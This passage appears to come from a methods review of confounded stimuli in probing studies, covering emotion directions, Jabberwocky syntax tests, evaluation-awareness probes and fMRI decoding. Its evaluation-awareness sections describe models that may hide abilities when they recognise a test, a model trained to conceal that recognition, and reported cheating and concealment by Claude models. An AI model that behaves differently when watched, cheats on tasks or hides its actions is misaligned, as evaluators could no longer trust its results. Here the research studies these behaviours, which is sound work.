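Vocabulary alone therefore recovers much of the pleasantness axis but little of the arousal axis, even though the stories do not name their emotions. The arousal result is less certain because the axis was stable only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might show similar structure, and treated the overall arrangement of emotions as a basic check.

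Plain keyword detection is still an unlikely explanation. Among the documents that most strongly activated Hollowell's directions, 148 contained the name of the relevant emotion, but the response peaked on that word in only nine of them. About half of the directions peaked on numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words, so the strongest token is a poor guide to what a direction represents.

### Changing only the dose

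Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the directions with nearly identical prompts. In one example, a user reports taking some number of milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers vary only the number. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the "afraid" direction becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels, while "calm" becomes less active. This parametric design controls vocabulary far more tightly than a pair of stories can.

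A second version compares doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg. In both prompts, the user says they feel great, their pain is gone, and they want more. Early layers show no clear difference between the prompts, but in later layers the "terrified" direction is more active for the larger dose. Only one digit differs between the prompts, so the model must have combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

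The number is still a possible confound, because a direction might respond to any large quantity. The direction does not respond in the early layers, which is evidence against this. A stronger control is to use prompts in which a larger number is better news, such as how many months of savings someone has left.

It is harder to tell whether the direction represents fear or danger, since the dose changes both. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that emotion directions may track situations, such as having few options left, which people tend to describe in emotional language. Peiris points out that steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of desperation in its text. Steering it away from "calm" also increased cheating, but with visible agitation.

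This evidence does not strongly favour either explanation, because people can also act out of desperation while appearing composed. Peiris proposes examining episodes in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed what it was doing. If SAE features for concealment were active while the emotion directions were not, this would show that the emotion directions fail to capture something important, but it would not show what they represent when they are active.

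A more direct test would describe exactly the same events and change only the character's emotional reaction. The story set partly does this. In one "calm" story, a cook learns that the head chef has suddenly retired and carries on cutting vegetables with steady strokes. But Claude was free to invent different events for each emotion within a topic, so situation and emotion still varied together.

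Sofroniew and colleagues say their directions probably retain some confounds from the stories. Hollowell also quotes the study's caveats that the stories may favour "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion" and that the directions may not capture "all or only the emotion concepts we intend".

Some later studies use parts of this design. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used stories, letters, diaries and other texts in six settings to build directions for 48 emotions, and discarded any text that named its emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used stories written by two different models to separate the structure of the model under study from patterns specific to the model that wrote the stories.

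The practice is not universal. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, still built their emotion directions from GoEmotions comments. They did use careful controls at a later stage, when they compared the effect of removing these directions from two small models with the effect of removing random directions, adjusted to change the activations by a similar amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy in judging sentiment by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and was not significant after correction. Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism specific to emotion.

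### Grammatical nonsense

Studies of grammar face the reverse problem, because meaning can reveal the answer. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model might choose "bark" over "barks" because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without identifying the subject. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this clue by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The title alludes to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence.

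The networks were LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. For each sentence, the researchers checked whether the network gave a higher probability to the singular or the plural form of a later word. The last column shows how often a baseline that always chose the more common form was correct on the nonsense sentences.

| Language | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences | More common form, nonsense sentences |
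|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 54.1% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 42.5% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 54.0% |

Accuracy fell by about 7 to 14 percentage points but stayed well above the baseline, which is good evidence that the networks had learned something about grammar apart from meaning. The English average, however, combines two opposite effects. With nonsense sentences, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause came between subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when two verbs shared a subject. Gulordava and colleagues think some of the original two-verb sentences were ambiguous. The English percentages are also less certain than those for the other languages because English had only 41 original sentences.

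Researchers also test grammar with minimal pairs. *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote templates, a program used them to generate the sentences, and crowdworkers checked the labels. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

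Generating pairs from templates makes it easier to control length and word frequency, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) found that BLiMP's template-generated sentences often have implausible meanings and little variety in structure. Good performance on BLiMP may therefore not carry over to more varied sentences. BLiMP also tests only a model's output, so it does not show how the model represents grammar.

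### Testing syntactic probes on Jabberwocky

By 2021, researchers often cited probes as evidence that language models represent syntax, the structure of sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, suspected that the probes were partly using meaning. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences in which invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", replaced many of the real ones. The grammatical structure stayed the same, so a probe that had isolated syntax should have done equally well.

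One probe predicted which words in a sentence are directly connected grammatically. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although for BERT it remained 20.4 points above a baseline that used no context. The other probe estimated how far apart words are in the sentence's structure. Its baseline ignored the words and guessed the most common structure for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from connecting each word to its neighbour.

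These results show that the probes relied partly on the particular words, but not that the models lack a representation of syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make the same distinction and say that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. Invented words are unfamiliar as well as meaningless, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliarity. The nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues avoid this problem because they use only real words.

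Keeman's emotion study included both kinds of test. Probes trained on texts with emotion words reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, whereas probes trained on the vignettes reached 0.93 to 0.99. The scores of the vignette-trained probes show that the models' activations contain information about the emotion even when the text doesn't name it. The lower transfer scores suggest that the other probes relied partly on features specific to their training texts. A researcher who ran only the transfer test might have attributed those lower scores to the models rather than the probes.

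*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used Jabberwocky sentences to test particular neurons. It first identified neurons that were important for real grammar, which depends on how phrases fit inside one another, and others that were important for artificial rules based only on word position. If the first group responded only to familiar, meaningful English, it should have overlapped little with the neurons important for Jabberwocky. The overlap was considerable, which supports the view that these neurons contribute to grammar. Models still handled real grammar better than the artificial rules when the words were invented, but by a smaller margin, so meaning or familiarity also mattered.

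*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) built a larger set of stimuli from 750 human-written sentences. Each sentence has a Jabberwocky version, a shuffled list of its content words and a shuffled list of invented words. A program chose invented words that matched the originals in length and in letter and sound patterns. Three more versions replace only one noun, verb or adjective, to measure the effect of a single unfamiliar word.

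The design resembles the four conditions of the language localizer, except that the new lists leave out function words. A difference between Jabberwocky sentences and nonword lists could therefore come from the function words or from the sentence structure. The results also depend on how the lists are made. The researchers found smaller differences between Jabberwocky sentences, word lists and nonword lists with an earlier set of stimuli, whose lists mixed words from different sentences.

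## Crossed designs: does a model recognise that it is being tested?

Developers test language models before release, and the results are useful only if a model behaves in a test as it would with real users. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability, or refuse requests that it would otherwise carry out. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is hard to study with unmatched stimuli, because test prompts and ordinary prompts differ in many ways besides their purpose.

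Asking a model whether it is being tested and searching its written reasoning for mentions of tests can give conflicting answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, the newer version identified tests more often than the older one (45.5% against 12.5%), but it spontaneously mentioned being tested less often (2.3% against 11.0%). Activations might show that a model recognises a test even when it does not say so.

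*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a signal in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The main probe was built from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with yes and no as lettered choices. The researchers ran the model on each question with each answer filled in, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer as the probe's direction. They used this direction to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of how well models understand their own circumstances. Half of the prompts are labelled "testing" and half "deployment", meaning ordinary use.

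The direction separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation rather than exploiting spurious correlations. The probe also classified all the prompts in one set of safety evaluations and 94% of those in another as tests, so Nguyen and colleagues warned that current safety tests may already look artificial to models.

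Test prompts do look different, however. A benchmark question usually has a fixed layout, often with four lettered options, while a user just types a request. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it misclassified some users' mathematical questions as tests. Length and special characters capture only a little of this difference. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on only the word counts from the same 400 prompts and reached an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier associated words such as "choice" and "would" with tests, and words such as "write" and "message" with users.

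This figure is the floor for the task, which measures how well simple surface properties of the input predict the label. Comparing it with 0.816 is unfair, as Noël points out, because the word classifier learned from this set's labels and the probe did not. But because the floor is so close to 1, any direction that partly follows layout or vocabulary will separate the two halves.

### Four kinds of prompt

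*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design to separate a prompt's format from its context, which is whether the prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening turns of MuTual dialogues | Original ShareGPT messages |

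The standard test questions come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are benchmarks of general knowledge, school science and school mathematics. Devbunova took users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova sampled messages with the same distribution of lengths as the questions, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

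Devbunova created the ordinary-use prompts in benchmark format by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 turn suitable ShareGPT messages into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The free-form test prompts came from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues.

As in earlier studies, the standard probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT messages. Format and context are perfectly correlated across these two cells, as in the apple example with ρ = 1, so no analysis can separate them. Another probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

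| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Original ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe therefore classified almost every user request as a test once the request was laid out like one. Rewriting the messages in formal academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect, so tone was not the cause. The results were similar at the other layers Devbunova reports.

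The 94.5% is strong evidence that the standard probe responds to format, but weaker evidence that the probe is wrong about what the model recognises. A model can infer a prompt's origin only from the text, and most people would also take a question with four lettered options for a test. The opening turn of a dialogue contains little to show that it comes from a benchmark, so the standard probe's 0% on MuTual may be reasonable.

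The other probe may have scored 100% on the same opening turns by learning to recognise their source, since both cells of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT and neither cell of tests does. It could also have used length, because MuTual turns are shorter than the other prompts, or phrasing typical of DeepSeek-V3, which the rewritten messages may share. Devbunova tested this probe on a random fifth of the data, which came from the same sources as its training examples. If the split did not keep each ShareGPT message together with its rewritten version, the probe may have been trained on one and tested on the other.

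Devbunova's further check on safety benchmarks fits this explanation. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as a test. A probe that had learned to recognise tests in general should have classified some of them as tests, although a harmful request can also look like a message from a real user. A stricter experiment would train probes on some benchmarks and user logs and test them on others, with both formats in each.

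The difference between format and recognition also matters to people who design tests. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* uses a probe to score how realistic a prompt is, then rewrites the prompt to seem more like ordinary use. On 371 role-playing prompts, rewriting raised the average score by 30%. If the probe mainly responds to format, some of that increase may come from a less test-like layout rather than a more believable situation.

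Devbunova concludes that the usual training data cannot isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The study used one model and only linear probes.

### Later studies with matched prompts

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to measure how well models themselves distinguish tests from ordinary use. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but scored 0.491 on the crossed set, slightly below chance. It classified tests in benchmark format very accurately but misclassified almost all user requests in the same format. Models therefore seem to rely on format too, which makes it more plausible that the standard probe was reading the model's own classification of the prompt, even if that classification was mistaken.

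In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues trained probes on SAD prompts and tested them on rewritten versions of other SAD prompts. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even though the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that rewriting disrupts the model's answer but not its internal distinction between tests and ordinary use. However, the two halves of SAD differ in subject matter as well as layout, and the rewrites preserve meaning, so a probe that detects subject matter would also score well on the rewritten prompts. Running a word-count classifier on those prompts would show how much of the 0.98 word counts alone can explain.

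Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their directions from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, the direction at the best layer separated tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The tests came from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and the ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. These two sets were not matched as the original pairs were, so the AUROC may partly reflect other differences between them.

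Comparing prompts within a single source avoids this problem. Heidari and colleagues used 1,000 MASK prompts to check whether the probe's score predicted how clearly a model's response showed awareness of being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six its peak was lower than the peak for random directions. This is limited evidence against the probe, because at most 6.1% of any model's responses showed even weak signs of awareness.

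Models rarely show signs that they believe they are being tested, so Donnelly and colleagues trained one to do so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. Researchers can use the symbol to label each prompt, which earlier studies lacked a way to do, and then compare prompts from the same collection that the model treated differently.

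Four probes built from contrasting prompts predicted the symbol poorly from activations recorded before it appeared, with median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four collections. The best probe, which was trained on reasoning that mentioned tests, had a median of 0.661. One of the contrasting-prompt probes reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A surface cue can therefore confound the comparison even within one benchmark.

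These low scores suggest that differences between sources helped probes in earlier studies. But the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests, so it mainly tracks exam-like questions and misses suspicion about the purpose of a request. Telling the model it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% in every collection tested, which is good evidence that the symbol is connected to evaluation and not only to question format. Another limitation is that the researchers built the probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may have changed.

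### Why a sample of words is not the whole language

All these studies use a small number of prompts to represent a much larger class. This can make a result look more certain than it is. Coleman raised the problem in psycholinguistics in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", according to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Words are treated as fixed if the analysis covers only the words in the experiment, and as random if you treat them as a sample from a larger population. The fallacy is to treat them as fixed and then draw a conclusion about the whole population.

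Suppose a researcher compares reading times for ten animal names and ten tool names, and the category has no effect. Reading times still vary from word to word, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The difference between the two sets' averages will therefore vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 40 × √(2/10), or about 18 milliseconds.

Now suppose that 100 people read all 20 words, and the difference between the two sets varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The standard error across people is 50/√100, or 5 milliseconds, so any difference above about 10 milliseconds will count as significant in an analysis that treats the words as fixed. Chance differences between the words will often be larger than that, so about 59% of such experiments would report an effect of category, when the intended false-positive rate is 5%. With 400 people the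 rate rises to about 79%, because the standard error shrinks but the words are still the same 20, so only adding words would lower the rate.

These invented numbers are extreme but not impossible. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ran simulations in which the rate of false positives was sometimes at least ten times the intended one. One remedy is to run separate tests across people (F1) and across words (F2), then combine them:

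min F′ = F1·F2 / (F1 + F2)

If both tests give 6, which would usually be significant, min F′ is only 3, which usually would not be.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, argued that standard analyses of brain scans make the same mistake with faces, words and other stimuli. Strictly speaking, the conclusions of these studies apply only to the stimuli shown. They reanalysed existing data with a model that treated stimuli as random, and found that the standard method had inflated test statistics by 50% to 200% in most datasets.

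Treating stimuli as fixed is reasonable if they are the whole population of interest, such as the ten digits. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, also defended the simpler test across people for experiments with well-controlled words. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the argument, careful matching greatly reduces the bias because it makes the sets less likely to differ by chance. But matching cannot help if the experiment contains only one example of each kind.

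### Thirty-six pairs of framings

A probe of evaluation awareness often relies on a single example of this kind, because the researcher chooses one way to tell a model that it is being tested and one way to tell it that it is not. That choice could affect claims about how awareness changes with model size.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that probe scores rise with model size, following a power law. They tested 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not follow the pattern, and cited reports that these models had been trained on benchmark data.

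*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including Qwen models, and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.586 for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered.

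Noël tested how much such a trend depends on wording. Noël wrote six framings that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and placed each around identical task texts. This gives 36 pairs of one test framing and one ordinary-use framing. For each pair, Noël subtracted the mean activations to get a direction, then applied it to the SAD prompts in four Qwen2.5 models. Each direction's score is the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

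All three pairs below use the same description of a test, in which human supervisors monitor the model's behaviour. Only the description of ordinary use differs between pairs.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
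| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent description would conclude that evaluation awareness increases with model size, while one who chose the private chat would conclude that it decreases. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

A wide range of correlations is unsurprising with only four models. If there were no real relationship, a correlation would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, so about one in five would be above 0.8 or below −0.8. Noël therefore split the scoring prompts in half at random and recomputed each trend on both halves. The trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. This suggests that each pair of framings produces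 a repeatable pattern across these four models.

The models are also a small sample, so the check does not show that size causes the pattern. Noël repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations were again a mix of positive and negative, but 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. Larger models may therefore tend to score higher, but the tendency is too weak to establish with a single pair of framings.

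The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions built with the same framings from different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different framings. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs of framings, 40% was specific to the description of the test and 32% to the description of ordinary use. Averaging over many framings would preserve the common part and reduce the parts specific to each description.

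### What the framings say about the published trends

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two published trends to the choice of prompt, because both correlations fall within the range that the 36 pairs produce. This explanation is doubtful because Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek both built their directions from the same 203 questions, which came from the study by Nguyen and colleagues. However, they tested different models and may have inserted the questions into different chat templates. Noël's experiment shows that framing can reverse a trend, but not that it caused this disagreement.

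Noël's other corrections affect the two studies differently. Choosing the best of many layers raises a score even when the direction means nothing. Subtracting an estimate of this advantage reduced the correlation with model size in Chaudhary and colleagues' data only from 0.60 to 0.56, so their result holds after this correction. Small Qwen2.5 models outscored larger ones under 18 of the 36 pairs. Contaminated training data should produce this anomaly under any framing, so the scores are not enough to show that contamination caused it.

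Manek had also reported that the best layer moves from near the end of the network in small models to near the beginning in large ones. In Qwen 2.5, it moved from 97% of the network's depth at 3 billion parameters to 2% at 14 billion. Noël found that the best layer is poorly defined, because many layers score almost equally well. Using a different sample of prompts typically moved it across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. The shift Manek reported is much larger than the typical uncertainty, but close to the largest.

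### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël measured the effect of framing with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory divides the variance in a set of scores between the things being measured and the choices made in measuring them. Stable differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

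The generalizability coefficient estimates how reliably a study can compare models if another researcher might have chosen different framings and items:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(k·n))

- σ²_m is the variance between the models' average scores.
- σ²_mw is the interaction between model and framing, which is large when different framings favour different models.
- σ²_mi is the interaction between model and items.
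- σ²_res is the remaining variance that affects comparisons between models.
- k is the number of pairs of framings, and n is the number of blocks of items.

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.80. A framing that raises every model's score by the same amount does not change the coefficient, because the differences between models stay the same.

The following values roughly reproduce Noël's results when σ²_m is set to 1: 47 for σ²_mw, 3.5 for σ²_mi and 4.5 for σ²_res.

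| Pairs of framings (k) | Blocks of items (n) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 28 | 0.80 |

With one pair of framings, the denominator contains the full 47 however many items the researcher adds. Ten pairs reduce that term to 4.7. For the same reason, extra participants in the reading experiment could not make up for having only 20 words. Noël's exact limits are 0.021 for unlimited items and 0.541 for unlimited framings.

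Which model scored highest depended on the framing. The smallest model scored highest under 11 pairs and the largest under 14. Noël measured the agreement between the 36 rankings with Kendall's W and found a value of 0.066, where 1 means all rankings are identical and a value close to 0 means they have little in common.

The model could account for a small share of the variance either because the instrument is poor or because the four models are alike. Averaged over all framings, their scores differed by 0.023, whereas the published scores for the same models differed by 0.102. Noël estimates that about nine pairs of framings would be enough if models differed as much as the published scores suggest. For OLMo-2, where the model accounted for 13.1% of the variance, the measured differences give a similar estimate of ten. The 0.8% share therefore describes one family of models and should not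 be applied to others.

Decisions that papers seldom report can matter as much as the framing. Noël scored the data with 12 variants of the method that all fit the published descriptions but differed in choices such as whether to include blank tokens when averaging activations. The choice of variant accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one stage of the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line of text reversed the sign of a main result.

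Noël acknowledges that the main estimates rest on four models from one family. The framings were also designed rather than sampled from those researchers write, and a more uniform set would probably have produced less disagreement. The 36 pairs reuse only 12 descriptions, so they provide less variety than 36 independent pairs would. Noël found that ignoring this reuse more than doubled the estimated reliability of the full design.

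Adding more framings would make the average score easier to reproduce, but would not change the prompts used for scoring. In all 36 cases these were the SAD prompts, and a word-count classifier predicts their labels almost perfectly. The resulting ranking of models could therefore be highly reliable but reflect how strongly each model responds to the layout of a multiple-choice question.

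## Decoding: what a probe's accuracy shows when other properties predict the answer

The main difficulty with evaluation-awareness probes is that surface properties of the text can also predict the label. Neuroscientists met a version of this problem before language models, when they began to train classifiers on brain scans, a method they call decoding or multivariate pattern analysis. A classifier combines many voxels, so it can find differences that leave a region's average response unchanged, but it can also pick up confounds that an ordinary contrast would cancel.

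### Why classifiers pick up confounds that averages cancel

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, traced this weakness to how researchers combine results across people. Each person in an ordinary contrast contributes a difference between two conditions, which can be positive or negative, while each person in a decoding study contributes a classifier's accuracy, which has no sign.

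Their example was research on whether a brain region's activity can be used to tell which of two rules a person is following, where a rule might set which button to press for each picture. People are often slower with one rule than the other. Suppose half the participants are slower with rule A and half with rule B, and a voxel responds to time spent on the task but not to the rule. In the invented numbers below, the voxel's response also varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.

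| Participants | Response, rule A | Response, rule B | Difference | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower with rule A | 11 | 10 | +1 | 69% |
| Slower with rule B | 10 | 11 | −1 | 69% |
| Group average | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 69% |

When a confound is balanced across participants, the differences it causes cancel in the group average of a subtraction study. In a decoding study, each classifier learns whichever difference holds for its own participant, so averaging the accuracies does not cancel the confound's effect.

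Todd and colleagues found this pattern in new fMRI data. Standard decoding appeared to reveal representations of the rules in prefrontal cortex, where an ordinary contrast showed no effect. After they controlled for reaction time, the decoding result disappeared. Earlier decoding studies may therefore have detected difficulty rather than rules. Prefrontal cortex may still represent the rules, though, because if people are slower with a rule that the brain represents less clearly, controlling for reaction time also removes part of the real signal. According to Discover's *fMRI More Voxels More Problems*, the objection applies to claims that a region represents some information, not to claims that its activity can predict behaviour.

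The same thing can happen when interpretability researchers average accuracies over datasets. If the positive examples are longer in one dataset and shorter in another, the differences in length cancel out overall, but a separate probe for each dataset can still use length.

### Removing a confound after the experiment

Researchers cannot always balance a confound in advance, because they do not know people's reaction times or brain sizes until they measure them. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, compared ways to control for confounds after measurement by decoding gender from structural brain scans of 217 people. Men's brains are about 15% larger on average, so a classifier could predict gender from brain size alone. Its accuracy would then not be evidence of local differences in anatomy, which such studies usually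 look for.

One way to control for brain size is to add it to the classifier's inputs. This works in an ordinary contrast because the researcher looks at each predictor's coefficient separately. But decoding produces a single accuracy, and adding a predictor that correlates with the label tends to raise it. Woolgar, Golland and Bode instead controlled for confounds one step earlier, while estimating how strongly each voxel responded to each condition. Snoek and colleagues point out that this cannot help with a property such as brain size, which varies between people rather than between moments in a scan.

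Another option is to discard scans until brain size no longer correlates with gender. In the study, this barely reduced accuracy, but simulations showed that the procedure inflates accuracy. It tends to remove scans that are hard to classify, so the remaining scans correlate more strongly with gender than the full set does. Dropping texts until two sets match in length is the same procedure and may introduce the same bias.

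The most common option is confound regression, which subtracts from each voxel the part that brain size predicts:

corrected value = X − b·C

X is the voxel's value, C is the person's brain size and b is the slope of a regression of X on C. When Snoek and colleagues applied this correction to the whole dataset before training, accuracy fell too far, in some cases significantly below chance. To see why, suppose brain size predicts gender almost perfectly. After the correction, men and women have almost exactly the same average voxel value across the whole dataset, closer than they would be by chance. If the men in the training set average slightly above the women, the men in the test set must average slightly below the women there. A classifier that has learned to label higher values as male then gets the test set wrong.

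The solution is to estimate b from the training scans alone and use that value to correct both the training and the test scans. This removed the bias in both the real and the simulated data. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, used this procedure to control for name length, because the researchers could choose famous names of matching length but could not choose the names of a participant's friends. Confound regression with a straight-line correction still leaves any curved relation between the confound and the voxel in place, and a flexible classifier may use it.

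In *The same analysis approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) recommend checking for such problems by running the whole analysis on design variables, control data and simulated data instead of brain data. For example, suppose an experiment balances order across four runs, with condition A first in two runs and second in the other two. If a researcher trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth, two of the three training runs always have the opposite order to the test run. A classifier that receives only the position of each trial is then wrong every time. Accuracy this far below 50% would show the researcher that the design and the analysis do not fit together.

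### Control tasks

The best-known early safeguard for probes of language models is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself instead of reading an answer that the model had already computed. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would teach it these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and preferred probes with high selectivity.

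A control task shows whether a probe is memorising, but it cannot detect a confound in the stimuli. Colour predicts ripeness in the unbalanced set of apples but does not predict labels that a researcher assigns at random. A simple probe that reads only colour will therefore do well on ripeness and badly on the control task, so its selectivity will be high. Shuffling the labels has the same limitation, because it breaks the label's link to the confound as well as its link to the target.

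Some later studies use several controls for this reason. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared their probes with three others, fitted to the untrained model, to random numbers and to the prompt's tokens alone. Only the comparison with prompt tokens tests whether surface properties of the text are enough to predict the answer.

### Changing only the nuisance property

AUROC cannot distinguish a score equal to T from a score equal to T + αN, as the apples showed, but only T + αN changes when the nuisance property changes by itself. Klein turned this difference into a test. For the biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped the person's first name, pronouns and other gendered nouns, leaving the rest of the text alone. Klein then computed

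nuisance sensitivity = average change in score after the edit / average gap in score between the two occupations

A sensitivity of 0 means changing the person's gender has no net effect on the score, and 1 means it shifts the score as much as changing the occupation would. Two language models checked the edits, and both accepted 93% of them. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved the scores by 1% to 6% of the gap.

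Of the 70 standard probes for Qwen2.5-7B, 66 had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best, and their sensitivities ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. The 90% agreement between gender and occupation in their training texts was close to that in the collection the biographies come from, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. A researcher who trained a probe on a natural sample could easily end up with one of the more sensitive ones.

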